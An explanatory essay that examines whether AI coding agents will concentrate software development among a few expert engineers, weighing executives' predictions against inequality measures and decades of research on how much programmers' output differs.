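# Does AI-Assisted Programming Concentrate Software Work Among a Few Top Engineers?

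## The claim and the background it needs

AI coding tools are programs that write and change software from instructions in ordinary language. They run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot, the first such tool to catch on widely, appeared in June 2022 and suggested the next bit of code as a programmer typed. Three years later, a programmer could give a tool a whole task, leave it to work, and come back to changes ready for checking. Some executives and commentators predict that a small number of expert engineers, each directing AI, will do most software development, and that firms will have little use for other engineers.

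An engineer is someone a firm pays to develop software, and an expert engineer is one who can judge and design it well. Expert engineers often have a senior title, long service or a large output, but none of these guarantees expertise.

### Four premises and a conclusion

People tend to make the claim in one breath. It comes apart into four premises:

1. Engineers in the same firm already differ widely in output, and the differences last.
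2. AI tools raise the best engineers' contribution most.
3. The extra code becomes finished software without more people.
4. Firms under cost pressure (a need to spend less on staff, to pay for AI, or both) therefore keep the few, and shed the rest or never hire them.

The conclusion is that development work concentrates: a few engineers come to account for a large part of it.

Any of the premises could be false even if the others were true. Engineers might differ enormously in ability, but the tools might help the weaker ones most, and a firm looking for savings could then prefer to keep its cheaper staff. Or the best engineers might write ten times as much code but ship hardly any more software, because the code has to wait to be checked. Economists use the term "pass-through" for the share of a gain in code that becomes a gain in finished software, and the argument works only if pass-through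 is high. Even then, a firm whose engineers can do more could either employ fewer of them or keep them all and build more.

### Who makes the claim and who doubts it

*AI Layoffs Aren't About AI*, by the technology writer Daniel Miessler (2026), comes closest to stating the whole argument. Miessler argues that AI cannot yet replace a big company's top performers but lets them take over everyone else's work, so companies would rather keep the top 10%, equip them with AI and dismiss the other 90%. He bases this on general observation and gives no figures on output.

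Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that "a single, very talented person" was starting to finish projects that used to need big teams, according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026). In April, on Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he spoke of one or two people building in a week what had taken dozens of people months. On the same call, the finance chief, Susan Li, said that a leaner company would help offset its heavy investments, which comes close to saying that Meta is under cost pressure. But Zuckerberg also expected Meta to build many more things than before, which is a reason to keep engineers. Meta drew up a plan for small "talent-dense" teams and then dropped most of it, according to a Reuters report quoted by Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers.

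In May 2026, Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, cut 14% of its staff and announced "AI-native pods", some of which might be a single person directing agents (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Coinbase didn’t just lay off 14% of its staff due to AI*, 2026). The Stack quotes his plan to concentrate the firm around "AI-native talent who can manage fleets of agents". But Axios notes in *AI becomes the easy alibi for waves of layoffs* (2026) that his memo to staff began with the state of the crypto market.

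Alfred Lin, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia, believes the best engineers gain most from AI. He estimates that the top 5–10% of builders have become three to five times more productive in a year and the median builder perhaps 10–20% more productive, as petesoder relates in *Engineers need to be the CEOs of agents. Are they ready?* The IMF's *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025) makes the more guarded claim that AI widens the gap between workers only if what separates them is judgement, meaning how well they weigh the consequences of a choice.

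The people quoted above do not all mean the same group by "the few". Miessler means those who were already the best performers, while Armstrong means the staff who are best at working with AI. The argument's premises fit together only if these are largely the same people, and nobody quoted above shows that they are.

Among the doubters, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide software work into deciding, executing and delivering. They argue that AI compresses execution, but that better models alone will not compress the other two stages. They also regard the well-known AI layoffs as "AI washing", in which firms blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The programmer Simon Willison is enthusiastic about AI-assisted development but finds claims of tenfold gains unconvincing, because typing code is a small part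 of an engineer's job. Refactoring, a publication on engineering management, disputes the idea of the star engineer altogether and holds that in the best teams "normal people do great work".

Other doubters accept that teams will shrink but deny that the profession will. Aliyah Camacho, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, expects both smaller teams and more demand for engineers, as Davison reports in *‘Tiny teams’ the future of software engineering* (2026). A business owner writing in Fortune (2026) describes how both could happen. The owner's firm, which used to make data dashboards, could never justify a team of three engineers, but it could justify one developer able to do the work of three, so it now builds its own web portals and mobile apps. One person does all of the firm's development, but the economy has gained another employer of developers. A count of jobs at large software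 companies would not include that hire.

### How a feature reaches its users

Most of these disagreements are about which parts of the job AI changes, so it helps to name the parts. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) sets out their usual order. Suppose an online shop wants to let customers leave a note for the courier, such as "behind the shed".

The work starts when a product manager, who decides what the software should do, writes down what customers want and files it in an issue tracker, a shared list of tasks. A senior engineer works out the design, deciding where to store the note, how long it may be, and which other parts of the shop's software must handle it. Another engineer, often a less senior one, then takes the issue.

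That engineer opens a branch, a private copy of the code, and writes the feature there. The feature needs a text box on the checkout page, a new field in the database, a line on the courier's screen and some tests. Every so often the engineer saves a group of related changes as a commit, with a short description, and anyone can later undo that commit as a unit. The courier note might take three or four commits.

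When the feature seems to work, the engineer opens a pull request, which proposes the changes to colleagues. A second engineer reviews the changes by reading the code and perhaps trying it out. The reviewer might notice that customers will type gate codes into the box, and that every employee in customer support would be able to read them. The first engineer limits who can see the note and resubmits the changes. The reviewer approves them, and one of the two merges the branch into the main code that everyone shares.

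Customers still don't see the change until a release, when the firm packages the current code under a version number and publishes it. Someone has to decide that the version is ready, and someone has to be on call in case orders start failing that night. By then, the courier note has involved a product manager, a senior engineer, the engineer who wrote it, a reviewer and whoever handles releases. In a small firm, two people may fill all five roles.

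Tido Carriero, vice president of engineering at Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, says in Forbes' *AI Coding Power Users Are Churning Out 46X More Code* (2026) that writing code by hand used to take up about 80% of a research and development budget. That seems to contradict Willison, who considers typing code a small part of the work, but the two are probably counting different things. A salary that a firm books under coding also pays for hours of reading old code, looking for faults and sitting in meetings, and a tool that speeds up typing doesn't reduce many of those hours. The smaller the part of the work that AI speeds up, the less plausible it is that the same few people can do all of it.

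### Three generations of tools

Demirer and colleagues sort the tools into three generations by how much of the sequence each takes over. Autocomplete suggests code as the engineer types. For example, once the engineer has named the new database field, it might suggest the lines that reject a note longer than 200 characters. The engineer then accepts them or keeps typing.

Interactive agents spread from early 2025. The engineer describes the courier note in a sentence or two, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again when a test fails. The engineer watches, corrects and approves the agent's work, and still fits the changes into the shared code.

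An autonomous agent takes a task and works alone. GitHub introduced one in May 2025. An engineer can assign it an issue, as they would a colleague, and it writes and tests the code on a cloud machine, then sends back a draft pull request. The distinction between the two sorts of agent has become less clear, since products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way.

| Step | Autocomplete | Interactive agent | Autonomous agent |
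|---|---|---|---|
| Code | speeds up the engineer's typing | writes it under the engineer's eye | writes it alone |
| Commit | no part | helps the engineer | makes it |
| Pull request | no part | helps the engineer | opens it |
| Release | no part | no part | no part |

The table follows Demirer and colleagues' model of software production. In their model, an agent's output counts only after a person has reviewed it, unless the agent has become good enough to need no review. How much agent output an engineer can review in an hour therefore limits how much that engineer can ship, however many agents they start. Demirer and colleagues see design work similarly. AI can propose several ways to store the courier's note, and a person has to pick one.

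### What heavy use costs

Providers measure and bill the use of these tools in tokens, small pieces of text that are often a short word or part of a longer one. Both the text a tool reads and the text it writes count. To add the courier note, an agent may read dozens of files before it writes a line, and after each failed test it has more text to read before it tries again. Autocomplete uses fewer tokens because it reads and writes only a little code.

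Running several agents in parallel multiplies an engineer's AI bill. In *Does AI/Vibe Coding Really Deliver 10x Productivity?*, Xu (2026) recounts a case that the AI company Anthropic published, in which 16 parallel agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The compiler came to 100,000 lines and cost roughly $20,000 in tokens, or about 20 cents a line. That is far less than an engineer's salary for the same amount of code, but far more than a firm is used to paying for one employee's software over a few weeks. A firm with hundreds of engineers working this way would notice the expense. Gergely lists Uber, Pinterest, Stripe and Coinbase among the companies that have already cut their AI bills by moving to cheaper open models.

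Token costs give a firm a reason to save on salaries and to limit AI use, perhaps to the engineers who get the most from it. Using AI also takes engineers' time, because they have to write the instructions, set up the agent and check its output.

### Three kinds of evidence

In a randomised experiment, chance decides which engineers get the tool, or which tasks they may use it for. The groups therefore differ at the start only by chance, so a difference at the end that is too large to be chance must come from the tool. These experiments give the clearest evidence of who gains most, but they usually run for weeks on a limited range of work, and they cannot show whether firms later hire fewer people.

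A before-and-after comparison with a control group takes people or firms that chose to adopt a tool and compares the change in their output with the change among others that had not adopted it. It can cover a hundred thousand people doing their ordinary work. Its weakness is that adopters choose when to start. An engineer who starts using an agent on the first day of a big project would have written more code that month anyway. Demirer and colleagues reduce this problem by matching each adopter with someone who had been about equally active over the preceding 12 weeks. They draw the match from the same calendar week a year earlier, because someone who appears not to use AI in the same year may be using it undetected. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, instead study 718 firms and use the differences in their adoption dates.

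A vendor's usage report counts what its own customers did. It can show how unevenly they use a tool. For example, Forbes relays Cursor's finding that its top 1% of users generate 46 times as much AI-written code a day as the median user. But such a report has no control group, so it cannot separate the tool's effects from selection, meaning differences that already existed between people who chose to use the tool and people who didn't. Gergely's *The Pulse* notes that Cursor draws its statistics from two years of its users' aggregated data, which leaves out everyone who never signed up. Even detailed session records don't show how long the work would have taken without AI. The research group METR (2026) had to estimate this when it used transcripts of engineers' work with Claude Code to measure the time they saved, because nobody had done the same tasks without AI.

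## What concentration means and how to measure it

Concentration is the degree to which a few people account for a large share of some total. To test a claim about it, we need to know which total, which people, and how to measure their share. Executives and investors tend to omit at least one of these. In his plan for Coinbase, Armstrong identifies the people as staff who can manage agents, but he doesn't specify a total. Lin gives multiples for the best builders and the median builder, but no unit for measuring what they build.

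### What might be concentrated

AI use is the easiest total to count, because providers bill for every token. Cursor has published inequality figures for its users. But tokens are an input to the work. An engineer can use many tokens on a task that produces nothing, and employees at some companies have competed to use the most.

The code each person writes is nearly as easy to count, since version-control systems record the author of every change. Researchers were measuring its concentration long before coding agents existed. *Assessing Code Authorship* (2017) traced the files of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, to their authors. In all but one release, half of the authors had three files or fewer each. The share of authors with more than 100 files was 7% in the first release and 3% in the last. *Analyzing the Productivity of GitHub Teams based on Formation Phase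 Activity* (2020) counted work events per person and found that high-performing teams of any size divided the work less equally than low-performing ones. This is only a correlation, and a single very busy contributor can raise both a team's output and its inequality.

Finished software is harder to attribute to individuals. Demirer and colleagues count releases, and most developers in their data publish none in a given week. A minority of developers therefore publishes all of a week's releases, but each release may contain the work of many others.

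Review and decision-making include approving changes, settling the design and judging whether a version is ready. This work can be concentrated among a few people even as writing code spreads to more of them. For example, if AI lets eight junior engineers write far more code but two senior engineers have to approve all of it, the juniors' share of the code may grow while the approvals stay with the two seniors.

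An engineer usually has one job or none, so jobs concentrate only in the sense that fewer people hold them, though pay can also become more unequal among those who remain. The prediction that a few experts will do most development is about finished software and jobs. Much more data is available on AI use and code, but it supports the prediction only if pass-through is high and firms respond by employing fewer people.

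### Measuring one team

Suppose ten engineers produce 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 20 units of finished work a week, 50 in all. Assume for now that a unit is a fair measure of value.

A top share is the percentage of the total that a given top group produces. The top two engineers, a fifth of the team, make 29 of the 50 units, or 58%. The top engineer alone makes 40%.

The Lorenz curve shows such shares for groups of every size. With engineers ranked from least to most productive, it plots the share of output that the lowest tenth produces, the lowest two tenths, and so on. In this team the lowest half produces 18% of the output and the lowest eight tenths produce 42%. If everyone produced the same amount, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The further it sags below that diagonal, the more unequal the team's output.

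The Gini coefficient turns the sag into a number. It is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal, and it runs from 0 (all equal) towards 1 (one person has everything). Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to picture: take the average difference between two people picked at random, and divide it by twice the mean. For figures sorted from lowest to highest, Damgaard, in *Gini Coefficient*, gives this formula:

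G = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n² μ)

Here n is the number of people, μ is their mean output, and xᵢ is the i-th lowest output. With ten engineers, the term in brackets runs from −9 for the lowest output to +9 for the highest, in steps of two. Multiplying each engineer's output by this term and adding the results gives 248. The denominator is 100 × 5 = 500, so the Gini is 0.496, or about 0.50.

One weakness of the Gini for measuring claims about "the few" is that it responds more to changes around the middle of a distribution than to changes at the very top. Our World in Data finds that the Gini for incomes follows the share of the richest 10% fairly closely, but can change only modestly when the share of the richest 1% changes a lot. Similarly, if four units moved from the team's second-best engineer to its best, the best engineer's share would rise from 40% to 48%, but the Gini would rise only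 from 0.50 to 0.51.

A percentile ratio divides the output of a person near the top by that of the median person. The usual one is p90/p50, where p90 is the level that separates the top tenth from everyone else. The median in this team is 3, so taking the ninth engineer's output of 9 as p90 gives a ratio of 3. The best engineer could double their output without changing this ratio.

The ratio between top and median users also isn't enough to calculate the top users' share of the code. At Cursor, the ratio between the top 1% of users and the median user is 46 to 1. If the other 99% all wrote the median amount, the top 1% would account for about a third of the code. The real share could be well above or below that, depending on how much the rest write.

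The absolute gap is the difference in units between two engineers. For the highest and lowest engineers in the team, it is 20 − 1 = 19.

### Three things that could happen to the team

In Case A, AI doubles everyone's output. In Case B, it triples the output of the bottom eight engineers and doubles that of the top two. In Case C, no one uses AI, the bottom five engineers leave, and the other five produce as much as before.

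| | Start | A: all double | B: lower eight triple, top two double | C: lowest five leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 50 | 100 | 121 | 41 |
| Share of the same top two engineers | 58% | 58% | 48% | 71% |
| Share of the top fifth | 58% | 58% | 48% | 49% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| p90/p50 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Absolute gap, highest to lowest | 19 | 38 | 37 | 17 |

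In Case A the gap doubles and every measure of shares stays the same. Economists have long argued over whether the gap or the shares matter. Shares, ratios and the Gini are relative measures. OFCE's *Are our inequality indicators biased?* points out that multiplying everyone's income by ten leaves them unchanged. A VoxEU column gives the example of two people in Vietnam who earned $1 and $10 a day in 1986 and, after thirty years of growth, would earn $8 and $80. The relative inequality between them is the same, but the difference in their daily incomes has grown from $9 to $72.

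An absolute measure stays the same when everyone's output rises by the same amount, as *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* sets out. If AI added five units a week to each engineer's output, the team would again produce 100 units, so the total alone could not distinguish this case from Case A. The gap would stay at 19, but the top two's share would fall from 58% to 39%, and the Gini would halve to 0.25.

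Case B is levelling, where the tool raises weaker workers' output by a larger percentage than stronger workers' output. The top two lose share and the Gini falls, but the gap nearly doubles because doubling 20 units adds far more than tripling one unit. World incomes followed the same pattern between 1975 and 2010, when, according to VoxEU, the global Gini fell from 0.739 to 0.631 while absolute inequality rose dramatically.

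Data on programmers also show a pattern similar to Case B. In the sample that Demirer and colleagues studied, interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 a week, and by 62% among the most active quarter, who had averaged 20.7. Applying those percentages to the averages gives a rough estimate of one more commit a week for the least active and thirteen more for the most active. Both sides of the debate over star engineers could therefore cite these data accurately, supporters of the view by using the increase in commits and opponents by using the percentages.

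Even the average gain depends on how engineers are weighted. In Case B, eight engineers gain 200% and two gain 100%, so the average gain is 180% if each engineer counts equally. Weighted by initial output, the average is 142%, which is the growth in the team's total output. Demirer and colleagues report averages that count each person equally, so if the least active people gain the most in percentage terms, the headline effects are larger than the growth in total code.

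The tool could instead amplify, raising stronger workers' output by the larger percentage. Suppose Lin is right, so that the best engineer becomes four times as productive and the other nine each gain 15%. The best engineer's share would rise from 40% to 70% and the Gini from 0.50 to 0.70, even if nobody left. Every relative measure would change, except a ratio that leaves out the top person. If AI amplifies as strongly as Lin believes, the effect should be easy to see in output data.

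### Fewer people, or less equal people

Case C resembles a layoff. The two best engineers produce as much as before, but their share of the team's output rises from 58% to 71%. The Gini falls from 0.50 to 0.38 because the people who left produced the least. The top fifth's share also falls, from 58% to 49%, but only because the top fifth is now one person instead of two.

Part of the fall in the Gini comes from the smaller team size. When one person does everything, the formula gives 0.9 for a team of ten but only 0.8 for a team of five. Damgaard corrects for this by multiplying the result by n/(n − 1), which leaves a smaller fall, from 0.55 before the layoff to 0.48 after it. The percentile ratio is meant for large groups and is less dependable here. It rises from 3 to 4 in the table, but with software that interpolates between neighbouring engineers, it would fall from 3.4 to 3.1.

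Miessler's forecast is an extreme version of Case C. If companies keep only the top 10%, one engineer from this team remains and produces 100% of the output. The Gini is then 0 because there is only one person to measure. Hiring has the opposite effect on both measures. Five new juniors who each produce one unit would reduce the top two's share to 53% and raise the Gini to 0.54.

The economist Albert Hirschman noticed this problem in 1945 while studying foreign trade. In a passage that Conversable Economist's *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020) quotes, he wrote that "control by the few" can arise because many producers have unequal shares or because few producers exist. The Gini measures only the inequality. Hirschman's remedy, which Orris Herfindahl later reinvented in a slightly different form, accounts for both. Herfindahl's version is the sum of the producers' squared shares. The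 team's index rises from 0.22 to 0.32 after the layoff, so by this measure its work has become more concentrated.

Dividing 1 by the index gives a figure that is easier to interpret. Ahern, Kong and Yan (2024), in *The Anatomy of Concentration*, call it the number of "effective firms", meaning the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. By this measure, the ten engineers are equivalent to about 4.5 engineers with equal shares at the start, 5.8 in Case B and 3.2 after the layoff.

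But squaring the shares gives the largest ones a lot of weight, and a different weighting can reverse the trend. Ahern and colleagues found that, measured with the Herfindahl index, employment in the average narrowly defined American industry became more concentrated after 1990, with the effective number of firms falling 40% by 2013, from 46.8. When they used the same data but gave the number of firms and the evenness of their shares equal weight, the effective number rose slightly, from 650 in 1990 to 693 in 2020.

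The practical way to measure concentration in a software team is to track named engineers' share of the work and report it with the team's headcount. If the same two engineers go from 58% to 71% of the work while a layoff halves the team, a reader can work out that the layoff caused the increase. The share done by "the top 20%" doesn't show this, and neither does a Gini coefficient on its own.

### Why lines, commits and pull requests are poor stand-ins for value

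Everyone on the invented team agreed on what counted as a unit of work, but real software development has no consensus measure of productivity, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge. They use weekly commits because commits are discrete, widely tracked and frequent.

How concentrated software work looks depends on the unit used to count it, even before considering the work's value. In one sample of developers who were about to adopt an agent, the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of weekly commits was a little under four times the mean. For lines of code changed by the same developers in the same weeks, it was 25 times the mean. Someone who copies a large library into a project can add tens of thousands of lines in one commit.

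The amount of code is therefore a poor measure of its value, and AI has made it a worse one. One engineer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) found AI-written code that contained the same thousand lines twice, next to an unused function. At another interviewee's organisation, AI-generated code grew from about 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, about 45 times the earlier rate. The interviewee believed the tool was adding value but could not estimate that value in pounds, and treated the volume of code as a warning sign rather than a target.

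The counts don't measure difficulty either. An engineer may spend a week finding out why one payment in ten thousand fails, and fix it by changing a single line. Forsgren, Storey and colleagues, in *The SPACE of Developer Productivity*, add that high activity can be a bad sign, since people may be working long hours to get around poor systems or planning. They also warn that an engineer's results depend on the assigned task. Someone given a minor feature can build it perfectly and have little effect on the business.

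*Who is the Real Hero?* (2023) compared each developer's share of commits in 174 open-source Java projects with an estimate of the value that developer had contributed. It found an average of 13 people per project (median 8) whose contribution fell well short of what their commits suggested. The estimate comes from a model and may be wrong about individuals, but if it is even roughly right, a list of a project's top contributors by commits includes some people who don't belong there.

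The largest omission is help given to others. Mentoring, sharing knowledge, advising on a design and working through problems with a colleague add little or nothing to a count of commits. Forsgren and colleagues call such work "invisible" and note that helping a team can reduce one's own output. This matters for the assumption in Case C that the remaining five engineers would carry on as before. If one of the five who left had been reviewing the best engineer's code all week, that engineer would soon ship fewer than 20 units.

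People also change how they work when someone counts their output. If a manager counts commits or pull requests, an engineer can split one change into five. *Measuring developer activity* is a page from DX, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering teams. In it, Forsgren warns that rewarding lines of code produces bloated software that costs more to maintain. Storey says there that the SPACE framework included lines of code only because practitioners were already using them, and advises against counting pull requests.

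## How much engineers differed before AI

The first premise is that engineers in the same firm already differed widely in output before they had AI tools, and that these differences last. Programmers have long used the term "10x engineer" for someone who does as much work as ten ordinary engineers. In *What Does 10x Mean?*, the software writer Steve McConnell calls a tenfold difference between programmers with the same experience "one of the most replicated results" in software engineering research.

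Alan Eustace, a vice president of engineering at Google, gave a much higher estimate, saying that one top-notch engineer was worth 300 times the average or more. But he meant value to the company, as Communications of the ACM points out, and his evidence was that single people had started services such as Gmail. An engineer can be very valuable for one good idea without producing more software than anyone else. The prediction that a few engineers will do most development depends on a large difference in output, because those few would have to do the work of everyone who leaves.

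### Twelve programmers in 1966

Much of the belief in 10x engineers goes back to one experiment, which was designed to compare two ways of using a computer. Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1966), in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance*, tested whether programmers worked faster "online", at a terminal connected to a shared computer, or "offline", where they handed in a program and waited for the result. The 12 programmers had an average of seven years' experience. Each wrote two programs, one that solved algebraic equations and one that found the only path through a maze. Each programmer debugged one program online and the other offline, with a two-hour wait for every offline run. Debugging ended when the program handled a standard set of test inputs without errors.

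Programmers debugged faster online, but the differences between individuals were larger than that effect. The slowest person took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. The times for the maze program were 26 hours and 1 hour. Coding times differed by 16 to 1 for the algebra program and 25 to 1 for the maze program, while the lengths of the finished programs differed by only about 6 to 1 and 5 to 1.

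Sackman and colleagues found that a few programmers took much longer than the rest. They concluded that one poor performer could use up as much time or money as 5, 10 or 20 good ones, and recommended finding ways to detect such people. Later writers instead quoted the same ratio as evidence of how good the best programmers are.

The ratio has serious faults. In *Programmer Variability* (1981), Dickey went back to the raw data, which the widely read version of the study had left out. The person who took 170 hours was working offline in machine language, while the person who took 6 hours was working online in a high-level language, which needs far fewer instructions for the same job. One of the two groups also had 4.6 times as much experience with the shared computer as the other. After allowing for such differences, Dickey attributed a range of only 5 to 1 to the programmers themselves.

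*The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) corrects the 28 to 1 ratio for debugging to 14 to 1 among people who worked under the same conditions, and to 9.5 to 1 when the machine-language programmers are excluded. These ratios would still support the claim of a tenfold difference if it made sense to compare the best person with the worst.

The ratio of the slowest time to the fastest isn't a good measure of how much engineers differ, because it depends on how many people take part. As a group grows, someone will eventually take longer than the slowest person so far, so the ratio can only increase. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (2020), which used data on more than 1,000 developers, likewise objects that the 1966 conclusion rests on the extremes among 12 people. Prechelt instead divides the median time of the slower half of a group by that of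 the faster half. The same method works for the slowest and fastest quarters, and a single extremely slow result has much less effect on either ratio.

Prechelt then applied these measures to a much larger collection of 1,491 work times, from 614 people working on 61 tasks.

| Comparison of work times | Debugging the algebra program, 1966 | Usual result in Prechelt's collection |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest person to fastest, online and offline mixed | 28 | – |
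| Slowest person to fastest, same conditions | 14 | rarely above 10, except for writing programs |
| Slowest quarter to fastest quarter | 5.8 | 2 to 3 |
| Slower half to faster half | 3.3 | under 2, except for writing programs |

The differences in the last two rows are worth money to an employer, but they are far less than tenfold. Most of the people in the collection were computer science students, whose training was more alike than that of a firm's engineers, so Prechelt warns that the variation at work may be larger. Some participants also saved time by handing in worse programs. Times varied most when people wrote programs and least when they reviewed documents or code for faults. A reviewer can stop at almost any point, so a better reviewer may find more faults in the same time, which work times would not show.

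A wide spread in work times usually means that some people are very slow, because times can't fall below zero but a struggling programmer can take almost any number of hours. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) analyzes Java programmers' times from a later study by Prechelt. The slowest took about 17 times as long as the fastest, but the ratio between the quartiles was 2.55. The ratio of the 90th percentile to the median was 3.7, from which *Vignettes* concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones. But these percentiles are in hours, so the person at the 90th percentile is slow. The ratio compares a slow programmer with a typical one and doesn't show how far the best programmers are ahead of typical ones.

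McConnell has continued to defend the tenfold figure. In Construx's *Origins of 10X*, he replies to the critic Laurent Bossavit, who had checked McConnell's citations and failed to find the support claimed for it. McConnell accepts that his terse references made the relevant passages hard to find, and goes through the studies again to point them out. The dispute is partly about what the figure means. Several experiments did find gaps of tenfold or more between their best and worst participants, but a firm that wants to dismiss most of its staff needs to know how its best engineers compare with its ordinary ones.

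### Colleagues who performed alike

The best-known later evidence comes from the Coding War Games, programming contests organised by the consultants Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister. According to Susan Cain, quoted in Farnam Street's *increasing the productivity of computer programmers and engineers* (2012), more than 600 developers from 92 companies took part. Each designed, coded and tested a program in their usual office during business hours. Each had a partner from the same company, but the two worked without communicating. The best participants outperformed the worst by 10 to 1.

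Prechelt calculated that in an earlier round with 166 developers from 35 organisations, the slower half took 1.9 times as long as the faster half. This agrees with the typical result from his collection, even though these were professionals working at their own desks.

Surprisingly, partners from the same company tended to perform at a similar level, and DeMarco and Lister concluded that organisations differed almost as much as individuals did. They thought the workplace was a large part of the reason, since some offices were quiet and private while programmers in others were constantly interrupted. Good programmers may also have gathered at good companies. We can't tell from the contests how much each explanation contributed, because nobody assigned programmers to companies at random.

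Under either explanation, the spread across the whole industry overstates the spread inside one firm. A company can only choose which of its own engineers to keep, so if they are more alike than engineers across the industry, it gains less from dismissing the weaker ones than the industry-wide ratios suggest. And if quiet offices produced the good results, an engineer who moves to a noisy one may lose the advantage.

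### The same person on another task

A one-off contest also cannot show whether someone is a slow programmer or a good programmer having a bad day. Researchers need several results from each person to tell the difference. In *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), Bill Nichols used records from a course on planning and measuring one's own programming. His employer, the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, taught the course for years. Everyone on it wrote the same ten programs and recorded how long each one took. Nichols used the records of the 494 people who wrote all ten in C.

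Most participants were professionals from industry, and a reasonably experienced programmer could finish the tasks in an afternoon. Nichols explains in Changelog's *The 10x developer myth* that he only later thought of using the course records to measure speed, so the participants had no reason to race.

On a single assignment, the slowest programmer took up to 55 times as long as the fastest, but the same people were seldom the fastest or slowest each time. Nichols ranked all 494 programmers on every assignment and found that the average programmer's best and worst ranks were 249 places apart, about half the class. On at least one assignment, 482 of them were faster than average, and 415 were slower than average on at least one. About half the variation in work time was between programmers, and the other half was within the same programmer across assignments.

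This split determines how far a manager can trust one impressive result. If half the variation is lasting, someone who scores above the class average on one assignment will, on average, beat it by about half as much on the next. The rest of the original margin came from luck, a good day, or a task that suited them.

Nichols found half of the variation within individuals, but luck matters less as results accumulate. If good and bad days are independent, averaging ten assignments cuts the random part of the variance to a tenth, so roughly 90% of the variation in people's averages reflects lasting differences. Over the whole course, the slowest person still took about 17 times as long as the fastest, although half of the programmers were within a factor of two of one another.

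Even when students all completed the same ten tasks, Nichols could distinguish the very best programmers from average ones but not good programmers from fairly good ones. He could say with confidence only that the top 5% belonged somewhere in the top 20%, and he could not reliably distinguish most of the others from about half of their classmates.

The course is an imperfect guide to differences within a firm. Nichols told Changelog that some participants were managers who had not programmed for a while, and including them probably made the slowest times slower. The ten assignments usually took a few weeks, so the data can show differences that lasted for weeks, but not whether the same people would have been ahead five years later. The instructions also specified exactly what to build, including the algorithm for the harder tasks, so participants had no opportunity to use a talent for deciding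 what to build or recognizing unnecessary work.

### Why totals look more unequal than speeds

The experiments timed everyone on the same task. When researchers instead count what people produce over months or years, they often find a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few people produce much of the total and the average is well above the median.

*The Best and the Rest* (Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis, 2012) examined 198 samples of researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and found that a heavy-tailed curve fitted nearly all of them better than a bell curve. It concluded that a small elite produces much of the output in many fields. None of the samples consisted of software engineers. James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett replied in 2014 that the result depended heavily on the choice of measures. O'Boyle and Aguinis had counted things like articles in leading journals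 and award nominations, which most people achieve rarely or never. Such counts put most people near zero and a few far above, even if their everyday performance follows a bell curve.

Contributions to open-source software, which anyone may read and help write, are similarly uneven. Audris Mockus, Roy Fielding and James Herbsleb found in 2002 that nearly 400 people had contributed code to the Apache web server, a program that delivers web pages, but the 15 most active made more than 80% of the changes. Fixes for reported faults were spread more widely, with the top 15 making about two thirds of them.

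A small core of contributors wrote most of Apache two decades before coding agents existed, which makes the prediction about AI less outlandish. But the top contributors' share of the code reveals little about their ability. The core contributors returned week after week, while many peripheral ones sent in a single fix for something that had annoyed them and never came back. Their small share doesn't show how fast they could work. Paid engineers in one firm all work roughly full time, so their hours differ much less. Apache also needed its peripheral contributors, who reported and fixed faults that the core had not.

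### What is known inside firms

Firms rarely publish data on individual output, and most of the available evidence comes from counts of activity in code repositories. *Individual Differences Limit Predicting Well-being and Productivity Using Software Repositories* (2021) followed developers at work and tried to predict their daily output, measured by commits, lines of code and files changed. The developers' reported well-being and other activities explained 3% of the variation. Adding stable differences between individuals to the model raised this to 52%.

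This is close to the half that Nichols found, but the two results mean different things because Nichols gave everyone the same ten assignments. In a firm, one engineer may spend the year building new screens while another investigates failures and advises colleagues. The first will make more commits nearly every day, and a statistical model will treat that as a stable difference between the two people, although much of it might come from their jobs.

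In a better-known finding about the low end of the distribution, Stanford researcher Yegor Denisov-Blanch announced in late 2024 that about 9.5% of the engineers in a sample of more than 50,000 did "virtually nothing". He meant that their output was less than a tenth of the median engineer's, according to a model that scores code changes as a panel of experts might. Some of these engineers may have been idle, but others may have been doing mentoring and design work that doesn't show up in code changes.

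If the figure is right, a firm could dismiss about a tenth of its engineers and lose hardly any code, with or without AI. That would support a much weaker version of the prediction, but it wouldn't show whether the best tenth could replace the 80% who produce ordinary amounts of software.

How work is assigned also affects comparisons among people who do write code. As Nichols points out, a firm's best programmers probably do its harder work, so a count of output may understate differences in skill. But the strongest engineer may get the important new project, where code accumulates quickly and the result is easy to notice.

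Nichols found almost no relation between years of experience and speed on his exercises. More experienced programmers were slightly slower, perhaps because firms had promoted the best ones into management. But the exercises were new to everyone, and years of service may help most with a firm's own code. For example, the engineer who wrote a payment system knows why it contains a strange-looking check and which other programs will fail without it. That engineer may be able to change the system in an hour, while an equally skilled newcomer needs two days.

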